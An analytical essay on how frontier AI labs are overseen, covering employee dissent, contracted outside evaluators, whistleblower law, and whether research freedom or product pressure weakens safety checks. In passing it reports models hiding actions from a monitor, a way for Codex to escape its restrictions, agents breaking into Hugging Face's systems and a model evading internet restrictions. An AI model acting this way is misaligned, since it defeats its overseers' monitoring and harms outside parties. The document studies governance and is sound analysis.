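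Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but such fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right to fire him, because employees who don't know what he did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. A small drop in employees' willingness to speak can make outsiders much less likely to learn of a problem. Suppose 20 employees know about a problem and each has an independent 10 percent chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does is 88 percent. If fear reduces each person's chance to 2 percent, the chance that at least one does falls to 33 percent.

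### Contracts for outside evaluators

Labs can also give outsiders access under a contract. In September Anthropic promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

By 15 October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware and office space, and their access to internal systems roughly matched that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, so METR seems to have negotiated well.

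Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot make all its safety evidence public because some is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Evaluators see the evidence instead and tell the public what they conclude.

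METR released its first conclusions on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was a contracted evaluator, yet it disagreed with Anthropic publicly, and it based its disagreement on a private version of the company's report that ordinary critics could not have read.

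Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR published a table describing what it could and could not discuss.

Cotra (2026) had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that the science of losing control of AI is too young to have settled methods for an auditor to apply, and that nobody can develop good standards by relying on "opaque judgment". Merton's peer control also depends on visible evidence.

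OpenAI's first pilot gave evaluators less freedom to publish. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site. Besides the hidden-actions flaw, they found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to escape its restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. The 61-page report went to OpenAI, and only a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could redact even the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose anything it removed.

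On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which sounds more like useful technical help than oversight.

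| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with redactions they could not disclose on their own |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what the company's risk teams see, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Findings without approval, subject to redactions METR can dispute |
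| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, including how any redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and approved staff | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Critics compared these terms with Altman's pledge. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report reposted by Head Topics. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Balesni recalled asking colleagues, in his last week at the company, why evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised access.

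OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It has also accepted some limits on its control. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo explains that OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI before it publishes something an employee told it, unless it can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

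### What each channel does better

An informal channel is much faster than a formal one. Korbak could message Greenblatt in seconds, while OpenAI took 65 days from Altman's pledge to announce its four agreements, and Anthropic's arrangement produced its first findings 54 days after the promise. OpenAI's pilot ended on 11 August, but the public learned of the flaws only on 22 October. The delay did give OpenAI time to repair them before anyone could exploit them.

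Informal contacts are also harder for management to steer, since the employee decides whom to ask. A company chooses its contracted evaluators and can decline to renew their agreements. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially, which reduces the pressure on them, but the company still picks them. But the employee's independence is fragile because the company pays her salary.

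Contracts protect secrets better than informal exchanges do. Evaluators in the OpenAI pilot used company devices that never left the building, whereas nobody can reconstruct what two people said in messages that have disappeared. A contract can also specify in advance who may see which information, which might have prevented the dispute over Korbak.

Outside evaluation and employee dissent depend partly on each other. An employee can tell an evaluator which records to look at, and an evaluator with access can find out whether the employee is right. OpenAI's rule on unapproved staff makes this difficult, because an employee worried about her manager has to let the company know she is talking to an evaluator. In October, METR proposed that developers permit private interviews with staff, which would address the problem directly.

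### Employee letters and the price of speaking

Employees who dissent as a group are harder to dismiss than a few researchers, but they must be free to speak. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the equity provision and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never used it. OpenAI promised not to take anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the agreements.

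Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign. He said he gave up equity to remain free to criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. A month later he told a newspaper about Microsoft's Bing test in India. If he had signed, the public might have learned of the test much later or not at all.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter known as "Right to Warn". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They asked companies to accept four principles, which The Verge Today summarised as no agreements that forbid criticism, an anonymous way to report problems, freedom to raise concerns in public, and no retaliation. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, which is some evidence that they feared reprisals.

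"Pacing the Frontier", a petition from July 2026, was far larger. Its signatories wanted the American government to pace AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang counted 1,386 signatures, including her own, and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab employees, which implies a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000.

The petition's effects are hard to separate from those of the July incident and Coxon's resignation. Amodei and Altman adopted the idea of pacing within two months. The companies also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators. That may help, but the petition's signers had asked for government action on the speed of development.

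Collective dissent does not always strengthen oversight, because employees who can speak freely may still side with a lab's leader against the people meant to check him. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, 95 percent of the staff signed a letter demanding that he return and the directors resign. The employees helped to defeat the directors, who had formal authority over the chief executive. Transformer notes that Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Jan Leike appear not to have signed.

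### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers from retaliation if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They may report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

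The law therefore covers some of what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted, but not their request to be allowed to go public. Its list of recipients does not include METR, reporters or researchers at other organisations. Balesni's discussions with a board member might qualify for protection if he reasonably believed that opaque models posed the kind of danger the law specifies. His conversations with Greenblatt probably would not qualify.

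SB 53 does help employees with the question of motive. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. In court, OpenAI could not cite a breach of trust without saying what it was.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, though most frontier researchers work in the United States. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

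California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is the official who receives reports in the state. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Bonta alleged that the company put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's employees are likely to be important witnesses on that point.

### When secrecy is a safety measure

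A lab can argue that its confidentiality rules are a safety measure, and that an employee who shares information without permission undermines it. Anyone who steals a powerful model's design or weights can run it without safeguards. News of a more capable but less readable architecture could also tempt rivals to copy it. After the Astra story, Pachocki worried about an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor.

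Every additional organisation that holds secrets also gives attackers another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but attackers would presumably try harder if they knew METR held a frontier lab's designs.

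So employees cannot reasonably claim a right to share anything with anyone they trust. But a confidentiality rule works as a safety process only if staff know what it forbids and have a permitted way to report a danger to people outside management's control. Otherwise, the company can treat disclosing an embarrassing fact as the same offence as stealing a design. The objection is also weak against sharing evidence of harm that contains no usable instructions. For example, an outsider can learn that a model hid its actions from a monitor without learning how to build the model.

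Architecture is the hardest case because the same information is valuable to both a thief and an evaluator. The three researchers feared designs that would let models do more of their thinking where people can't see it. Under Anthropic's agreement, METR is not allowed to learn anything about architectures. It can still test how well people can follow a model's reasoning, but it may be unable to find out whether a design change made the reasoning harder to follow or whether the next model will be worse.

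Anthropic's worry about leaks is reasonable, since METR works with several rival labs. Yet labs already run a similar risk whenever a researcher such as Noam Shazeer joins a competitor. A lab would add little to that risk if it showed the relevant parts of a design to one or two evaluators on its own premises and barred them from joining a competitor for a year.

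## Research freedom or product pressure as the cause of weak safety processes

People who try to explain why AI labs skip tests or miss warnings mostly blame either research culture or commercial pressure. On the first view, scientists from universities never got used to asking permission. On the second, a company with a launch date has a reason to finish its checks early. Giving managers more control over researchers would help if researchers have too much freedom, but it would make things worse if the managers are the ones in a hurry.

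### What each explanation predicts

If autonomy is the main cause, safety checks should be weakest in exploratory work, where researchers have the most control, and improve as managers take over. If commercial pressure is the main cause, safety checks should be weakest just before a launch and get worse as competition grows.

The effects of research freedom and product pressure are easiest to tell apart over time. In Aghion and colleagues' model, managers direct scientists more closely as the product becomes more valuable. A lab that turns commercial should therefore lose researcher autonomy and gain commercial pressure at about the same time. Its safety checks should then improve if autonomy was what weakened them, and get worse if commercial pressure is the cause.

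Research freedom and product pressure can both weaken safety processes in the same company. Microsoft's researchers published WizardLM-2 without a required test, and the company's search business reportedly tried out GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

Growth alone could also weaken checks, without anyone being careless or greedy. If a lab's experiments triple in a year while its reviewers only double, each experiment gets a third less attention. Checks should then fall behind where work grows fastest, whoever controls it, and catch up when the company pauses or hires more reviewers. Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group, made a similar point when he told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's culture had "risen up out of super-hyper-growth". Growth is hard to separate from commercial pressure, though, since companies usually grow this fast to beat competitors.

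### An explosion at Texas Tech

University laboratories are useful for studying the effects of autonomy because their professors have plenty of it and most have no product to launch. On 7 January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University was stirring an explosive nickel compound when it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, from October 2011, reconstructs how it happened.

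The two professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams per batch, but they had told only some of their students and assumed that senior students would tell the rest. None of the students the investigators interviewed knew of a strict limit. The injured student and a first-year he was mentoring wanted a single batch large enough for all their tests, so they decided to make about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit. They didn't consult the professors, and no written rule at any level of the university required them to. The students had found that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet, and assumed that a large amount would behave the same way.

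Texas Tech had a safety office, which inspected the chemistry department's 118 laboratories and often found violations, but it had no power to close a laboratory. It reported to the vice president for administration and finance, and had no direct line to anyone who could make professors follow its recommendations. The head of department received the inspection reports but was also a professor with research to run. Some professors thought the inspectors were "building a case" against them, and said they could not "babysit" their students. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found academic "fiefdoms" at the university, where professors regarded outside inspections as an infringement of their academic freedom.

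This closely matches what the autonomy explanation predicts. The laboratory also failed to learn from a near miss. A student in the same research groups had once confused units and made 30 grams of a known explosive. A professor immediately divided it into safer quantities, but nobody reported the incident outside the groups. The student who later lost his fingers had witnessed the incident.

Academic freedom did not rule out prior approval, however. The agreements that funded the project required committees to approve certain kinds of research in advance, including work with human subjects, laboratory animals and recombinant DNA, but not work with explosives. University scientists had accepted advance review where a funder or the law required it, so the gap at Texas Tech was partly due to the lack of such a requirement.

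Once someone objected, every university in the programme voluntarily halted its work with explosive materials until outside experts had audited its procedures. The halts lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere, compared with roughly a month for Anthropic's freeze on RL environments and 11 days for OpenAI's September pause.

### Universities, government and industry compared

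One accident cannot show whether universities are worse at safety than companies, because investigators rarely visit laboratories that haven't had an accident. Imke Schroeder and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) analyzed survey answers from 991 laboratory workers at American universities, 133 in government and 120 in private industry. According to UCLA's summary, *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015), industry researchers complied significantly better with rules on lab coats and eye protection than researchers in universities or government.

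The survey result favours the autonomy explanation, since the industry researchers were under commercial pressure and still complied best. But researchers in government laboratories also complied less than those in industry, even though they usually have managers and have no products to launch. Something other than academic freedom may explain the difference, such as companies' fear of paying for injuries. Requiring lab coats also doesn't delay a product, so the survey provides little evidence about checks that would postpone a launch.

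The larger difference was between university laboratories. Among junior researchers whose professor did not actively support safety, 72 percent reported witnessing or experiencing three or more major injuries, compared with 36 percent of those whose professor actively checked on safety. Schroeder warned that the relationship was "not necessarily causal". Professors in more dangerous fields may differ in other ways, and a junior researcher who has seen several bad accidents may judge the professor more harshly. Still, these professors had broadly similar freedom and seem to have used it very differently. An AI team leader's behavior may likewise matter more than the amount of autonomy the company allows.

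Researchers in all three settings rated the risk of their work lower than their employers did. The American answers came from an international survey that found similar confidence. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* gives early results from about 2,400 scientists, 86 percent of whom thought their laboratory was safe, though just under half had been injured. People who do risky work every day are poor judges of the risk, whether they work for a university or a company, and this is a reason for oversight whether research freedom or product pressure causes weak safety processes.

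### How safety staff obtain compliance

Giving managers more control does not automatically improve compliance. In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) followed an American research university with more than 500 laboratories, which they call Eastern, for six years as it built a new safety management system. For about 50 years, Eastern's safety specialists had largely managed themselves, with each group reporting on its own work once a year, and nothing had gone visibly wrong. In 1999, the Environmental Protection Agency inspected the university for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations of hazardous-waste law.

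Eastern's leaders took this seriously and spent heavily on training, inspections, checklists and databases, but a gap remained between the rules and what happened in the laboratories. Front-line safety staff narrowed it by asking questions of anyone who might know something, piecing together the different answers, and working out compromises that a particular laboratory could accept. Huising and Silbey describe the result as "close to compliant" and do not think perfect compliance is possible.

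Safety staff could work this way only if the university was under outside pressure, they had unscheduled time, and their managers left the details to them. In Bailyn's terms, the safety staff themselves needed operational autonomy. The senior managers overseeing the system couldn't see how this work produced compliance, so a manager trying to tighten control might well have abolished it.

Eastern was an unusually committed and well-funded university, and complying with waste regulations is not the same as preventing accidents. But if the finding carries over, an AI lab may benefit less from adding forms and sign-offs than from having a few safety engineers with time to sit with a research team and learn how it works.

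### Where the comparison with AI fails

A chemist who takes a foolish risk is likely to be among the injured, yet fear of injury was not enough to ensure safe work at Texas Tech. AI researchers lack even that incentive, because a model trained on a faulty reward can cause trouble at another company without harming the researcher who wrote the reward.

Chemical hazards are also much better understood than AI hazards. An inspector can see that someone is not wearing goggles, and an experienced chemist could have told the students that 10 grams was too much. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what an untested AI model might do. Some checks in AI labs may therefore be weak because the science is missing, not because of research freedom or product pressure.

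Other differences make autonomy a less likely cause of weak oversight in AI companies than in universities. A tenured professor brings in grants, is hard to dismiss and runs a laboratory that the university may hesitate to close. An AI researcher relies on the company's chips, and the company can quickly withdraw access to them. Evidence from universities can show that researcher freedom is enough to weaken oversight without launch deadlines, but not how much of the problem it causes in companies that also have those deadlines.

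### Researchers who accepted review

The autonomy explanation assumes that people from an academic culture resist review. An experiment that damaged Facebook's reputation led the company to test this assumption, though only loosely. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread between people. It showed some users fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words. Emotions did spread, but very slightly. When Facebook published the study with academic co-authors in 2014, many people were angry that it had relied on its general terms of use instead of asking for consent. Cornell University's ethics board had not reviewed the experiment, on the grounds that Facebook had collected the data itself.

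Facebook responded with training and a review process, which two of its employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described in *Evolving the IRB* (2016). Managers who knew the subject screened research proposals and passed the harder ones to a standing group of employees with expertise that included law, ethics and policy. The reviewers considered the research's benefits and possible harm, what users would expect, and how the company would protect their data. Facebook's researchers continued to work and publish under these rules.

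All the reviewers worked for Facebook, and the public could not see how often they refused a project. The process may have protected the company's reputation at least as much as its users. The origin of the process does not fit either explanation well. The experiment that led to it asked an academic question and was meant for a journal, so curiosity seems to explain it better than product pressure does. But Facebook's product teams constantly tested changes to the news feed on users without publishing anything. The public learned about this experiment, and Facebook came under pressure to review its research, only because its researchers had kept the academic habit of publishing.

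*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a Stanford University panel that reviewed 41 proposals from academics to a large AI grant programme in its first year. Applicants had to write down the risks their project posed to society and what they would do about them. Professors from several disciplines then commented, sometimes over several rounds, and the researchers received no money until the process was complete.

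In a survey afterwards, all 26 respondents were willing to submit future projects to the panel, and 58 percent said that it had influenced the design of their research. With so few respondents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure runs from 37 to 77 percent. Researchers may also hesitate to criticise a panel that can hold up their grants, and the survey did not measure whether the panel prevented any harm.

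Even so, Stanford's experience weakens the idea that academics will not tolerate checks. Its panel asked for a statement of risks at the start and then mostly left researchers to decide how to work, which probably made the check easier to accept. The industrial scientists Bailyn studied had resented needing constant approval for small things. An AI lab could copy Stanford's method by requiring a statement of risks before it grants a large block of compute.

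### The compute promised to Leike's team

The best-known complaint about product pressure came from Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities.

The newsletter Obsolete cites a Fortune report that OpenAI never gave the team the promised fifth of the company's compute. If so, the leaders broke a specific public commitment, which is better evidence than a general complaint about culture.

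It is less clear that the chips went to products. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent far more that year on R&D compute than on running models for users. Much of the compute Leike's team wanted may therefore have gone to other researchers, most likely those working on the next model. Commercial pressure could still be the reason, since that model would become a product, but OpenAI's leaders may simply have found capability research more exciting. Leike was closer to the decision than any outsider, and he blamed products. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, soon afterwards.

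His case concerns safety research more than a safety process. A company can still run every required test when a team lacks compute. The shortage does damage later, when the company needs a test that nobody had the resources to develop.

Many other safety staff have left. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that resignations had decimated OpenAI's research staff working on the safety of very capable AI. Gizmodo later listed a series of safety leaders leaving OpenAI, ending with Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). He could have meant commercial pressure, but the phrase is general enough to describe many workplaces.

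Resignations are poor evidence of why a lab's safety processes are weak. People who leave for a better salary don't write open letters, and a researcher who believes AI may be catastrophic might leave even a careful company. High turnover can itself weaken safety checks, though, because each new head of safety has to learn which warnings worried the last one.

### Less time to test

Changes in testing time are better evidence because they follow one company over two years. Drawing on eight people who knew the process, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models for dangerous abilities. Testers previously had several months, such as the six they had for GPT-4 in 2023. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The sources blamed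 pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation can replace some of the lost time, but it is unclear how much. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

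If testers have the same chance of finding a dangerous ability each day and need 60 days on average, they have a 95 percent chance of finding it in six months but only an 11 percent chance in one week. Automated tests that do ten days' work in one would raise the one-week chance to 69 percent. To match six months of the original testing in one week, the tests would have to work about 26 times as fast. That speedup is believable for questions a program can score, but much less so for abilities nobody has thought to test for.

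The trend fits the commercial explanation well. OpenAI's testers had less time by 2025 than in its early years, even though managers had more control over research. Its competitors were also stronger by then. Growth may have contributed, since a company that releases more models has to divide its testers among them. But growth doesn't fully explain the lack of time, because a company short of testers can postpone a launch.

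Pressure to skip checks has sometimes come from the top of a company. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. The article said that before his brief removal in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was among those who complained to the board. On this account, a research leader was trying to restrain a chief executive, which is the opposite of what the autonomy explanation would suggest. However, "seemingly" is a cautious word, and Altman's critics had reasons to describe him unfavourably.

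### Robinson's objection to trial and error

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

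Robinson argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, finding problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow with the systems' abilities. He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He called his colleagues "smart" and wrote that they "work hard, and try to make good choices", but that the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

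An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. OpenAI had acted on this by stopping several kinds of work that summer, and Constantin notes that it shelved a new Astra model the same week, after the model failed its safety tests. Robinson could fairly answer that this was trial and error, because the pauses came after the failures.

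Robinson blames the rush to launch, but the incidents he cites did not happen at launches. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* mentions two of them, a swarm of agents and a model that got around restrictions on internet access, both inside OpenAI during evaluation and training. Launch pressure could still be responsible if it drew attention and staff away from internal work. But researchers' autonomy would also produce exploratory work with weak checks, and growth would produce work that multiplied faster than its safeguards. Robinson had spent years writing reports for launches, so he would have seen launch pressure more clearly than any other cause.

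### Whose habit is trial and error?

Trial and error is an academic habit, and the peer control that Merton described starts when there is a result to examine. The students at Texas Tech were working by trial and error when they concluded from small wet samples that a large wet sample would be safe.

Releasing early is also a start-up habit. Facebook's old motto was "move fast and break things", and before Altman ran OpenAI full time he was president of Y Combinator, an investor that encourages young companies to launch early and improve the product once they have users. Under "iterative deployment", OpenAI releases a product as a start-up would and justifies the release partly by what researchers will learn from it.

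Academic and start-up habits differ in who is harmed by a failure. A failed university experiment mostly affects the experimenters, whereas a start-up learns from failures that affect its customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that looked like an academic experiment, but the failure harmed outsiders, as a start-up's product failure does, and Hugging Face had never agreed to take part.

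Both habits are sensible if failures are small enough to survive and each trial resembles the last. Both conditions can fail with a more capable model, as they did when students whose experience was with a few hundred milligrams of explosive worked with 10 grams.

A good objection to Robinson's preferred alternative is that aviation and nuclear power did not begin with their present safeguards, and learned many of them from accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, acknowledge this history but doubt that AI can repeat it. Some harms from AI may be irreversible or worldwide, and its abilities may improve faster than people can add safeguards. Labs can still borrow what other industries learned, but not a list of the ways an AI system fails, because other industries never needed one.

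### Do more commercial companies have stronger rules?

If research culture weakens safety processes, companies with less of it should have stronger ones. A rough comparison is possible because Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, scored lowest, at 8 percent.

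Anthropic has a stronger research culture than most of the 12 companies, so this is slight evidence against the autonomy explanation. It is only slight because the scores measure what companies promise in writing, not what they do, and a smaller company has fewer people to write frameworks. Anthropic is also under heavy commercial pressure, so its score doesn't support the commercial explanation either.

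Almost all of the 12 companies were weak in internal oversight of risk. Eight scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues write that in other industries such arrangements help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the missing oversight. In large companies, the people who make the product are responsible for its risks, and risk specialists support and challenge them. Internal auditors, who are independent of senior management and report to the board of directors, check whether this works. The safety office at Texas Tech had no comparable way to report to anyone with power over the professors.

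Internal audit is useful because it does not require knowing whether research freedom or product pressure is the cause. Auditors could discover that researchers ignore a test, or that executives cut it short. Schuett admits that audits slow work down and that senior managers can gain undue influence over the auditors. Auditors also have to recognise bad practice, which is harder when the field has not agreed on what good practice is.

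### How the predictions fare

| Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: checks are weakest in exploratory work | WizardLM-2; evaluations and smaller runs that OpenAI did not fully monitor | The Indian test of GPT-4 | Partly right |
| Autonomy: checks improve as managers take control | Freezes and pauses that managers ordered in 2026 | OpenAI's testing time fell as its managers gained control | Mostly wrong |
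| Commerce: checks are weakest before launches | Days of testing for o3; the Indian test | Launches had more formal checks than training runs did | Partly right |
| Commerce: checks worsen as competition grows | From six months of testing for GPT-4 to days for later models | Pauses and a shelved model in 2026 | Right until 2025, unclear since |
| Growth: checks lag where work multiplies fastest | Anthropic's environments before its April freeze | A backlog does not explain the Indian test | Right where anyone has looked |

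The autonomy explanation is strongest in accounting for where checks are missing. Labs built their formal procedures around releases, and internal research had fewer such procedures. But managers usually decide how to design a company's procedures, so weak checks on exploratory work can also result from managers who cared mainly about what customers would see.

Research freedom is weakest as an explanation for what happens when managers take over. Central control of compute did not bring an independent check on the largest models, and testing time fell during the same years. When leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI later wanted to stop work, their researchers stopped. Managers were therefore able to impose checks, but they did not always choose to.

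Commercial pressure explains the shorter tests well, but it has trouble explaining why the labs paused work in 2026, when competition was fiercer than ever. The pauses may have been commercially sensible, because another break-in might have led to lawsuits and regulation. But if commercial pressure can explain both skipping a check and adding one, it doesn't predict which a company will do. A better version of the explanation would say that companies guard against harm they expect to suffer themselves, and cut checks whose failure would mostly hurt other people.

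The clearest single case, Anthropic's overwhelmed reviewers, points to growth as the cause of weak safety processes. But the account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in an explanation that blames nobody.

### What nobody has measured

No public study has compared the same lab's safety processes before and after managers took control of its research. Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind in 2023 and Meta's reorganisation in 2025 would both allow such a comparison. A researcher would need to know which tests each group ran in the year before and the year after, how long the tests took, and how often someone refused to approve a project. The companies probably have records of most of this.

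No one has published how testing time varies with competition across a large number of launches. A useful study would record how many days testers had with a nearly final model before its release, and how close that release was to a rival's launch. If testers had 25 days on average in quiet months and ten when a rival had just released something, commercial pressure would be the most likely explanation. But if the difference disappeared after accounting for how many models each tester had to examine at once, growth would be a better explanation.

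AI also has no equivalent of Schroeder's survey, one that asks a large sample of researchers at several labs whether their team leader checks on safety, how many incidents they have seen, and who could have stopped the work. The survey would have to be anonymous and come from outside the companies. It would be cheap, and it could show whether AI teams whose researchers have equal freedom differ as much as the university laboratories did.
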